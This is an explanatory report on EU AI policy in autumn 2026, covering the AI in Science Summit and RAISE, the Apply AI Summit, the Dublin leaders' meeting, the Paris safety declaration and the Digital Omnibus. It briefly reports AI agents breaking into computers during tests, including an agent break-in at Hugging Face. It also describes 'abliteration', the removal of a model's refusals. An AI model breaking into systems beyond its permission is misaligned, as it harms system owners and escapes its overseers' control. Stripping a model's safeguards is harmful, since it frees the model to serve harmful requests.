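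| 15 October | Informal meeting of the EU's Digital Diplomacy Network | Dublin | The network of member states' digital ambassadors | Separate meeting |
| 15–16 October | AI in Science Summit | Dublin | Ireland's research department, with University College Dublin and Research Ireland | Flagship summit |
| 16 November | DIGITAL SME Summit | Brussels | European DIGITAL SME Alliance | In the calendar of the Commission's Apply AI Alliance |
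| 16 November | Information session on funding for a media platform | Online | European Commission | Part of the Apply AI strategy |
| 17 November | Apply AI Summit | Brussels and online | The Commission's AI Office | Flagship summit |

EU leaders also debated AI in Dublin on 13 November (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026), but that meeting was not one of the flagship summits.

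Other organisations could add "partner events" to the programme. In its *Call for Partner Events*, the European Commission invited members of the Apply AI Alliance to propose them through a short survey, and it then selected which to feature. The Alliance is a forum for discussing AI and its effects on the economy and society. Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, told readers they could join the Alliance and share their own views and events.

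This arrangement was more open than the one at the RDS, where the organisers chose every speaker and guest. A trade union or a patients' group could in principle have joined the Alliance and proposed an event. But the Commission still made the final selection, and a place on a map of partner events is worth much less than a slot on a stage with commissioners. The CWU's counter-summit would not have qualified anyway, because it ended three days before the month began.

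The Commission also planned an online platform, a virtual trade fair with an exhibition of innovative projects. It was meant to link the three summits and let people exchange ideas "throughout the month". But *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, a European Commission press release of 16 November, gives the online conference's dates as 16 to 20 November, so it overlapped with the Brussels summit but not with the two in Dublin. An earlier version may have run in October, though the press release does not mention one.

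### The Digital Diplomacy Network

The Digital Diplomacy Network was due to meet informally in Dublin on 15 October. Its members are the diplomats who handle technology for their governments, for example in talks with other countries about AI safety or with large companies about cyberattacks.

In September Micheál Martin endorsed the declaration on frontier models, and persuading more governments to sign it would fit the role of digital ambassadors. But informal meetings like the one in Dublin do not adopt binding decisions, and no outcome from it seems to be public.

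### The AI in Science Summit

The RDS agenda listed no academics, but researchers had their own summit over the next two days, 15 and 16 October, according to the Irish Presidency's *AI in Science Summit 2026 (AIS26)*. The Commission's calendar lists only 15 October. Ireland's Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science organised the event, and University College Dublin and Research Ireland, the state's research funding agency, coordinated it.

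The annual conference helps carry out the EU's strategy for AI in science. Its 2026 theme was "Reaching a New Level of Ambition in Research and Innovation". The organisers argued that AI can speed up existing methods and may also open completely new areas of research. For example, biologists can use AI to sort microscope images faster, and also to design proteins that do not exist in nature, which was barely possible before.

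The programme had keynotes, a central strand on AI as a tool for research in any field, and others on particular fields. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, helped organise a track called "Science for AI" (ELLIS, 2026). While the summit focused on using AI in science, this track covered the basic machine learning research that produces better AI systems. Europe needs both kinds of work if it wants its scientists to use European models as well as American ones.

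The science summit partly supports the government's defence of the RDS programme, which was that research would get its turn later in the month. But the critics had mostly wanted experts who study how AI affects workers or patients, and a physicist who explains how AI helps to analyse data is not a substitute. The researchers also spoke a day after the company executives, at a different conference.

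#### What RAISE is

The main announcements concerned RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. According to ELLIS (2025), this Commission initiative aims to provide computing resources, data and ways for researchers to work together. A university laboratory may have an excellent idea for an AI model but lack the computing power, data or engineers to train it. RAISE is meant to help by sharing these across Europe.

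The Commission had already launched RAISE in Copenhagen in November 2025, at the first AI in Science Summit, which around 1,000 people attended. The news in Dublin was that companies and foundations would start contributing.

The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that seven organisations had made the first commitments:

- the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation that funds research
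- the chipmaker Nvidia
- the scientific publishers Elsevier and Frontiers
- the drug company Sanofi
- the AI developers Mistral and Google DeepMind

Contributors can provide access to advanced models, computing capacity, software licences, data, training or money, or pay for scholarships and fellowships. The Commission wants these pledges to add to public research funding, and the scheme remains open to others. The Commission calls the contributors "enablers" of AI in science, according to CDE Universitat de València (2026), a Spanish centre for EU documentation.

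The Brussels Times' report doesn't include the total value of the pledges or each organisation's share, so it is hard to say how much the scheme will matter. In-kind gifts are also difficult to value. A software company can value a thousand free licences at the full retail price, although an extra licence costs it almost nothing. Computing time is a more substantial gift, because a chip that a university is using can't serve a paying customer.

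Each organisation has to show sustained support for science beyond its direct commercial interests. This condition is sensible but hard to apply, because a company can benefit even if it asks for nothing in return. A doctoral student who spends four years working with one company's models and chips will probably ask for the same ones in her first job. The free cloud credits in the AI accelerator for Irish start-ups raised the same problem.

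RAISE has two advantages over the accelerator in this respect. Five of its seven contributors are European, whereas the accelerator's best-known partners are mostly American. The Commission will also review the scheme every year, and contributors are due to present their progress at future science summits. If they report actual hours of computing time and the number of researchers who used it, outsiders can compare these figures with the promises. Nobody has reported a similar mechanism for the Dublin Declaration.

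Nvidia, Sanofi, Mistral and Google had all been on the agenda at the RDS. They talked about AI on Wednesday and made pledges on Thursday, which is at least more concrete than what most companies produced at the first event.

#### The other announcements in Dublin

Mistral also agreed to work with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, on what the two described as the largest foundation model in physics. Developers train a foundation model on a very large amount of data and can then adapt it to many tasks. A model trained on records of particle collisions, for example, might help researchers simulate new collisions or spot unusual events.

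The partnership fits the EU's aims unusually well because it pairs a European AI company with a European laboratory that has enormous amounts of data. But the agreement is to build a model, and physicists will be able to judge the partnership only once the model exists and they have compared it with the specialised software they already use.

RAISE also opened three connected websites. The RAISE Hub lets researchers look for people, data, computing power and expertise in one place, according to *RAISE Hub* (2026) by EGI, a federation of computing centres for research. The RAISE Forum is for discussion, and the RAISE Observatory collects information about AI in science.

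These sites had been in preparation for some time, and by July RAISE's page *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* was describing the forum as a place for consultation and feedback. The page belongs to a working group that deals with questions such as how to keep public trust in science that relies on AI, and how privacy and intellectual property law should change. Few other parts of the month's programme had a permanent place for such questions.

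The Commission presented a new version of its "living" guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research, so called because it keeps updating them. It described this revision as the most extensive so far. Earlier versions advised researchers, for example, to disclose substantial use of AI and to avoid relying on it for sensitive work such as peer review. The guidelines are advice, but a university or research funder can make them a condition for its own staff or grants.

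None of the reported results was a scientific finding. They concerned resources and rules for research, which is reasonable for a policy conference.

### Events between the summits

On 16 November the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, held its annual summit in Brussels. The European Commission described the organiser as Europe's largest network of such companies and included the summit in the Apply AI Alliance's calendar, though the listing does not necessarily make it an official partner event. Small firms could attend both this summit and the Commission's on one trip.

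On the same afternoon, the Commission ran a two-hour online session for potential applicants for funding to build an EU media platform. The platform would be shared, multilingual infrastructure for European news and audiovisual media, according to ideal-ist's *Event calendar*, which lists events on EU research funding. A small broadcaster in Slovenia or Latvia could benefit from shared translation tools that it could not afford to develop alone.

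On 16 November the Commission also published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments and asked for comments. IHREC might have found it more useful than any of the speeches that week. The AI Act requires certain organisations to examine how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before they start using it. For instance, a public office that wants software to help decide who gets a benefit would have to consider whether the software treats disabled applicants unfairly. The template would give such offices a standard questionnaire. The consultation was part of the ordinary work of applying the AI Act and had no formal connection to European AI Innovation Month.

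### The Apply AI Summit in Brussels

The Commission held the closing summit on 17 November at the EGG, an events venue in Brussels. Virkkunen hosted the event, which marked one year of the Apply AI strategy. People could apply for a place until 13 November, according to the European Commission's *Apply AI Summit*, while the Dublin summit had no public application for delegates.

Much of the advance publicity came from the Commission. Tech.eu's *Apply AI Summit brings Europe’s push for real-world AI adoption to Brussels* (2026), published in September, is a news-style article labelled "Sponsored by the European Commission". It shows that the organisers wanted to emphasise start-ups, industrial AI, skills, investment and infrastructure.

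The draft agenda had an hour-long opening panel, a speech by Virkkunen and 16 parallel sessions of 45 minutes each:

| Time | Parallel sessions |
|---|---|
| 11:15 | Energy; public administration; frontier AI; cybersecurity |
| 14:00 | The AI Act and innovation; robotics; healthcare; environment and climate |
| 15:00 | Workforce; agriculture and food; media; AI safety |
| 16:15 | Mobility; electronic communications; manufacturing; defence |

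This agenda covered several subjects that the Dublin programme had neglected. Energy and public administration had their own sessions, although no energy supplier or public agency had been on stage at the RDS. The workforce session was more than four times as long as the ten minutes the CWU and Technology Ireland had shared. AI safety also had a session, whereas in Dublin it came up mainly because Demis Hassabis and Brad Smith chose to talk about it.

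The sessions ran in parallel, so each participant could attend only four of the 16. The sessions on the workforce and on safety took place at the same time, so a trade unionist interested in both had to pick one. No session had fundamental rights in its title, although speakers could have discussed them in the sessions on the AI Act or healthcare.

The summit also introduced the Apply AI Startup Award. Ten finalists were to present their companies, and Virkkunen would then give awards to three start-ups that had developed AI for strategic sectors. The Commission's release mentions no prize money.

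#### Attendance and results

The Commission planned for 900 people in the hall. The day before the summit, it expected nearly 1,000, plus 2,500 on the online platform. The 2,500 appears to be a maximum, since the summit's page describes the platform as able to host "up to" that number. No attendance count seems to have appeared by early December.

The Commission had also apparently published no total attendance for the month as a whole, no evaluation and no report on what the partner events achieved. Three weeks is a short time for an official evaluation, so this may change. But the month's stated aims, to discuss and showcase AI, were so broad that almost any series of conferences would meet them. The Commission set no measurable goals beforehand, so an evaluator would first have to decide what counted as success.

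The Commission's announcement of the Brussels summit lists discussions, examples of AI in use and the start-up award as highlights. It too contains no new law, spending programme or adoption target.

#### The objection to "AI first"

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, reread the Apply AI strategy after seeing an announcement of the summit. In *Apply AI*, published before the month began, Dignum (2026) objected to the strategy's "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions.

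Dignum thinks an AI-first policy starts in the wrong place. An organisation should first settle what it wants to achieve and for whom, and then ask whether AI is the right means. She calls this "Question Zero". Suppose a city wants to respond to housing repair requests more quickly. Under an AI-first policy, officials might begin with software that sorts the requests by urgency. If they began with Question Zero, they might discover that the city has too few plumbers, a shortage that faster sorting would not solve.

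The Commission could reply that it only asks organisations to consider AI, and that they can still reject it. In its strategy, it tells them to weigh benefits and risks, as Dignum acknowledges. Considering a tool takes little effort, and many small firms have probably never looked seriously at what AI could do for them.

Dignum answers that a default in favour of AI puts the burden of proof on people who doubt it, which is a good point about how organisations behave. An official who recommends AI is following the policy, but one who recommends hiring plumbers has to justify not using AI. The effect depends on how managers apply the policy, and neither Dignum nor the Commission offers evidence on that.

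Dignum's article criticises the strategy and does not review the summit. The organisers included regulation through a session on "the AI Act and innovation", but nothing in the published agenda was obviously about when an organisation should decide against AI.

### New and old money

On the day of the Brussels summit, the Commission opened two calls for research proposals worth €297 million. The applications come under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and the deadline is 18 March 2027. In the European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, the Commission divided the money as follows:

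| Subject | Topics | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI projects | 4 | €107 million |
| Advanced photonics (technology that uses light) and a forum on emerging technologies | 2 | €29 million |
| Data services, energy-efficient AI processing and data centres | 3 | €112 million |
| Virtual worlds and digital standards | 3 | €49 million |

The four AI topics are robotics, faster adoption in key sectors, European AI for low- and middle-income countries, and frontier AI with "safety by design", meaning that developers build safety in from the start. The last topic is directly relevant to the break-ins that Hassabis and Smith discussed in Dublin, but this kind of research takes years and will not help much with the agents that companies are releasing now.

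The €297 million total overstates how much was for AI. The first category makes up 36% of it. Adding the third, which also deals largely with AI computing, brings the share to 74%.

The calls were new on 17 November, but their funding belongs to the Horizon Europe work programme for 2026 and 2027, which the Commission had already planned. The announcement doesn't mention the Apply AI Summit, so the shared date may be a coincidence. The Commission had also already announced the €1 billion for the Apply AI strategy in October 2025, and in April 2026 it said it had already earmarked €1 billion in funding calls, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

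The main outputs of the month can be sorted in the same way:

| Output | What was new | What existed before |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Pledges from seven organisations, three websites | The initiative itself, launched in November 2025 |
| Physics model | The agreement between Mistral and CERN | Nothing reported |
| Guidelines on generative AI in research | A major revision | Earlier versions |
| Apply AI Startup Award | The first awards | Nothing, as this was the first edition |
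| Horizon Europe calls | The opening for applications | The work programme that pays for them |
| Apply AI funding | No new total reported | About €1 billion, announced in October 2025 |

By this measure, the science summit produced more that was new than the Brussels event, which sounded much larger. The Commission also had limited room to announce large sums, because the EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027 and governments were still negotiating the next one.

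The next day, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable appealed for a dedicated share for AI in that budget, which covers 2028 to 2034, according to Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026). A dedicated share would protect AI spending from competition with other research and digital projects, but it would also make the money harder to move if another technology turned out to matter more. The company heads have an interest in the outcome, though they may still be right that Europe needs investment.

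### How many European firms use AI

The case for a campaign to promote AI adoption in Europe depends partly on which survey one uses. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that 91% of organisations in Europe used AI in 2025, up from 80% a year earlier (Newsweek, 2026).

By contrast, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was about 55% among large companies and 17% among small ones.

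The two figures come from different groups. Eurostat surveys a representative sample of firms, most of which are small. The AI Index has in past years taken its figure from a McKinsey survey of managers, whose employers tend to be larger and more international. That survey also counts an organisation as a user if it uses AI in even one part of its business. Eurostat's figure is more useful for the Apply AI strategy, which is partly aimed at smaller firms.

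Even Eurostat's figure probably misses some use. Some of the people in Microsoft's high estimate for Ireland presumably use a chatbot at work though their employer has not adopted one, and a manager answering a survey may not know about it. A company that buys an official system may therefore only be replacing chatbots its staff already use.

The EU wants 75% of businesses to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030. A firm that only stores its files in the cloud can count toward that target, so it is a poor measure of AI use. If the share of firms using AI kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach just over half by 2030. Growth could well be faster, since AI models have improved a lot since Eurostat's 2025 survey.

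## The EU leaders' AI meeting in Dublin and the rest of the presidency

On 13 November, a month after the conference at the RDS, the leaders of the 27 EU countries met at the Convention Centre Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI. They called for more investment and less dependence on foreign suppliers, but took no binding decision on AI. On 21 October, Ireland had already got the member states to agree on the data bill in the Digital Omnibus.

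### How the meeting differed from the October summit

Ireland hosted both events but had much less control over the leaders' meeting. António Costa called that meeting, set its agenda and chaired it as president of the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, hosted it, and his department organised it, according to *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU.

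| | International AI Summit | Leaders' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 October | 13 November |
| Convener | The Irish government, with the Commission | António Costa |
| Participants | Executives, ministers, commissioners and other guests, with 1,500 expected | The 27 national leaders and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen |
| Outside speakers | 37 slots for business, one for a trade union | An AI executive and a scientist |
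| Public access | Live stream | Private discussion |
| Power to decide | None | No formal decisions, but the leaders can direct their own governments |

The European Council sets the EU's political direction but doesn't pass laws. Leaders normally set that direction in written conclusions, which they don't adopt at informal meetings like this one. But unlike anyone in the audience at the RDS, a prime minister persuaded at such a meeting can tell the finance minister to fund a supercomputer. The same leaders must also agree unanimously on the EU's next long-term budget, which would provide much of the public money for AI.

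### Why Costa called it

Costa sent out the invitations ten days before the meeting. He wrote that AI was developing so quickly that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (Costa, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, 2026). On X, he said the meeting was meant to strengthen competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on AI governance (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026).

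The leaders were due to discuss first how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in the AI value chain, the series of suppliers from chipmakers to the companies that sell finished AI systems. They would then discuss safety, security and the governance of advanced AI. Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, thought this agenda reflected a tension in EU policy, since the current Commission wants competitive European AI companies, while the EU spent the previous decade writing rules for technology companies.

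Recent events had made both subjects more urgent. AI agents had broken into computers during tests that summer. In October, SpaceX had slowed Ukraine's drones, which depend on its satellites, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Carolan cited a BBC report that a planned European alternative to SpaceX's Starlink network was not expected until 2029. The slowdown was an example of what can happen when a supplier changes a service that is a "critical dependency", though it was a military problem rather than an AI one.

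The European Council's steering note, a background paper for the leaders, described a similar dependence in AI. Companies based outside Europe supply much of the computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to the summary of the note in EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account agrees with the larger agencies' reports where they overlap.

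American envoys had flown into Dublin to meet Zelensky, and Ukraine was added to the agenda alongside AI. The leaders' firmest result that afternoon was Costa's announcement that the EU institutions would negotiate for Europe on the war together with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

### Mensch and Hinton

Costa invited two outside speakers. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, was to discuss Europe's position in the global AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, was to speak on safety, cybersecurity, employment and AI's effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

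Euronews confirmed that Mensch and Hinton both took part, but neither man's briefing appears to be public. Mensch had a commercial interest in the subject, because Mistral would benefit from cheaper European computing power and from governments preferring European models. Hinton had less to gain, though his warnings about AI are more severe than those of many other researchers.

Costa gave one of the two outside speaking places to Hinton, a critic of the industry, though Hinton is an expert on how AI systems learn rather than on the people they affect. According to EconoTimes, the leaders did discuss some of the concerns that IHREC and the unions had raised before the October summit, including fundamental rights and the labour market. They also discussed children's rights.

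### What the leaders concluded

The reported conclusions come mostly from what Costa and von der Leyen said afterwards, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than a text signed by all 27 leaders. Costa said Europe had to adopt AI faster, reduce critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He also stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed". Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice, had made almost the same argument at the RDS.

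Von der Leyen made headlines by estimating that Europe needed at least €500 billion, but news outlets differed on what the money was for. Xinhua reported that it was for Europe's wider technological sovereignty. The Austrian news agency APA, in trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), mentioned computing power and developing Europe's own leading models, while the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) described the whole sum as investment in computing power. Spending it all on data centres would be a very different plan from spreading it across chips, satellites, software and models.

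She expected the money to come from private investors and the next EU budget, mainly through a new European Competitiveness Fund, which Costa also considered decisive. The Commission had proposed roughly €400 billion for that fund and the research programme tied to it. That money would have to cover defence, health and clean industry as well as digital technology. Even if governments accepted the whole proposal, most of the €500 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

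EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reports that, according to the steering note, investors from outside the EU often take on large, risky projects in a way that European investors have not matched. If private American funds pay for Europe's new data centres, Europe will have more computing power, but foreign owners may control it.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted faster decisions and said European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Providing customers costs governments the least, because they already buy a lot of software. But switching to European suppliers is awkward for Ireland, which taxes the profits of Microsoft and other American suppliers. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

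Leaders agreed no follow-up measures on AI, but they are to return to the subject on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium. AI's effects on society will also be a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit. In a speech in early December, Costa said that AI would "redefine Europe's social model" and urged a humane approach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026).

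Von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next meeting. On 30 November, NewsIreland.EU published *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). The report describes a "blueprint" presented to the Commission. Receiving a blueprint does not commit the Commission to spending anything, so "launches" was too strong. The headline's claim that Dublin was defending US tech fits the position Ireland had taken in Berlin a year earlier.

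### Why the gigafactories were late

Von der Leyen also said that Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, two more than the original limit, and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them. Construction had not yet begun in earnest.

| Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|
| €20 billion | Original fund for up to five gigafactories |
| €30 billion | Money expected for seven gigafactories, as of November 2026 |
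| €200 billion | InvestAI, the wider Commission programme that included the original €20 billion |
| €500 billion | Von der Leyen's estimate of the investment Europe needs |

The average per site is about €4 billion under the first plan and €4.3 billion under the second, so most of the extra money pays for two more sites rather than bigger ones. "Mobilise" means that the Commission hopes to attract this much in total, including private investment that investors have not necessarily promised.

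Stanciuc attributed the delay to a dispute among member states over how much the 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness. A gigafactory takes years to build and then needs electricity, staff and new chips, so a company deciding whether to invest billions would presumably want to know how much public money will arrive after 2027. Governments with strong technology industries may also expect to win more of the competitiveness money than poorer countries, which tend to prefer regional and farm funding.

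Costa and von der Leyen did not settle this dispute in Dublin, and the leaders' account left open how governments and private investors would share the cost of building AI capacity. Electricity is another constraint, and the leaders discussed access to clean and affordable energy, a familiar problem in Ireland.

### The Paris declaration

Four days before the Dublin meeting, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The Dutch government published it the next day, 10 November, which is why both dates appear in accounts of it. Neither Ireland nor the EU is on the list of signatories that Government.nl printed:

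- **Governments:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia

The signatories made commitments in three areas. They promised a common framework for testing the most capable models and managing their risks, with a public collection of test methods and results. They accepted that each actor's responsibility depends on its role. They also want early warning systems, so that companies quickly tell governments and other developers when they discover a dangerous failure.

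The developers' part is the most specific. They committed to building mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is close to the safety brake Brad Smith of Microsoft had proposed at the RDS. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why internal use matters, since OpenAI was only testing its agent at the time. Both companies signed.

The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone who can download a model's weights (its internal numbers) can try this, so a company cannot simply turn it off. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks without losing their jobs.

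The companies went further on independent testing in Paris than Smith or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had in their reported remarks in Dublin. But they promised to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and did not say who decides when that is. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. Google, Meta, Amazon, the United States and China are not among the signatories.

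Ireland's absence is a little surprising, because Martin and the Commission had both supported the September call for control of frontier models, which the Paris signatories name as part of the groundwork for their text. There is no public explanation. Martin was about to host some 50 leaders and may have been busy. The Commission had less need of a voluntary promise, since it can already enforce testing duties under the AI Act. France and Britain were missing from the first list in September but signed in Paris, so a missing signature is weak evidence of whether a government cares about AI safety.

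### The November protests

Protesters in Dublin that week were mostly concerned with war, not AI. On Thursday 12 November about 500 people marched from O'Connell Street to the Dáil, according to The University Times' *500 March in Dublin in Protest of EU Summit* (2026). They called for sanctions on Israel, for the American military to leave Shannon Airport, and for Ireland to keep its neutrality and the "triple lock". Under the triple lock, the UN, the government and the Dáil must all approve before Ireland sends more than a dozen soldiers on a mission abroad.

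The march took place on the day of the European Political Community summit, a security meeting of about 50 leaders from inside and outside the EU, not on the day of the AI discussion. Police called in the public order unit at another protest, about Palestine, and the newspaper had reported plans for fuel protests on the Friday. The demonstration most closely related to AI was the national protest against data centres on 7 November.

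The police presence was heavy. O'Keeffe (2026), in *European summit protesters quietly marshalled as gardaí swell streets*, wrote that protesters had little choice but to follow the narrow path that the gardaí (police) had cleared. Officials also feared that a recent rise in bomb threats and hacking was connected with the presidency. Carolan reported that bomb threats had emptied several schools and forced RTÉ to stop its live radio broadcasts for more than an hour, and that hackers had attacked the refrigerators in 13 Irish supermarkets.

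### The Digital Omnibus after 14 October

On 21 October, a week after the summit, the member states' ambassadors gave Ireland a mandate to negotiate with the European Parliament on the data omnibus. Two attempts earlier in the year had failed, one of them under Irish chairmanship, so the mandate was a success for the presidency.

White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, gives the main terms:

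| Subject | What the member states agreed |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Keep the present definition and clarify the standards for coded ("pseudonymised") data |
| AI training | Clarify the legal ground for using personal data and require safeguards |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Allow some use in AI training and biometric identity checks, with new safeguards |
| Cookies | No consent needed to provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure |
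| Cyberattack reports | National reporting points instead of the single EU portal |

The member states sided with privacy groups and refused to adopt the Commission's definition of personal data. The EU's data protection authorities had warned that it would greatly narrow what counts as personal data. The member states were less protective on AI. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summarised the result as opening personal data to AI training and weakening data protection, while giving companies' trade secrets more protection.

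The Irish ministers described it differently. Helen McEntee, the foreign affairs and trade minister, said the text would simplify the EU's digital rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Thomas Byrne, the minister for European affairs, expected lower costs and more innovation. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the bill. A website that no longer needs a banner to count its visitors saves money with little effect on anyone's privacy, but letting a developer train a model on people's health data affects privacy much more.

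The member states' decision on reporting cyberattacks also shows that large companies did not get everything they wanted. A bank with branches in ten countries would probably prefer one EU portal to ten national ones, but the governments chose to keep control of the reports.

The bill could still affect the unions that had complained about the October summit. On 17 November, Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* collection, described a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, had defended their rights at work by using their right to see the data a company holds about them. A worker whose shifts are assigned by software may have no other way to find out how it treats her. The study examined the Commission's version, so its findings may not apply to the text the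 member states agreed.

The bill had not become law by early December. Parliament's position was not due until February, so Ireland will hand a negotiating position to Lithuania, which will conduct the negotiations.

### Did the summit influence the mandate?

No source appears to attribute the agreement to the October summit, which took place a week earlier. In November, Carolan mentioned the summit and the Omnibus in the same paragraph but did not say that one had affected the other.

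The September leak of the AI-training clause had already made a large effect unlikely, and two documents from early October support that conclusion. On 5 October the Dutch government told its parliament that Ireland would probably ask for a mandate soon, according to its *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). The next day Ströbele Romero reported that the member states were close to agreement and that the disputed permission for AI training looked likely to pass.

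Companies could also talk to Irish officials outside the summit. Around the start of October, Google hosted a drinks reception in Brussels for the Irish presidency, where policymakers and diplomats met people from the digital industry, according to The Brussels Times. Protesters outside held a placard that read "Shame on Ireland".

### Other work on AI before December

Ireland had no comparable result on the AI Act itself, because the member states had finished amending it in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

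Telecommunications ministers or their deputies met in Brussels on 1 December with AI on the agenda. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο Συμβούλιο Τηλεπικοινωνιών ΕΕ η Κύπρος* (2026) reported that Cyprus had presented its views on AI, digital networks and satellite services, but mentioned no decision. Two days later, industry ministers debated an industrial accelerator act and a public procurement act, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The procurement act could affect Mistral and its competitors if it changed how governments choose software suppliers, though neither act is an AI law.

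In October, Ireland launched Intelligence: Applied, a €150 million programme to speed up the use of AI in the economy and the public sector. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, promoted it at the Tallinn Digital Summit in Estonia the following month, according to Anglo Celt's *Harness AI* (2026). The programme may well be the adoption strategy that officials had planned to launch at the RDS, under a new name, since the purpose and the month match. Its budget is more than seven times that of the national accelerator programme for start-ups.
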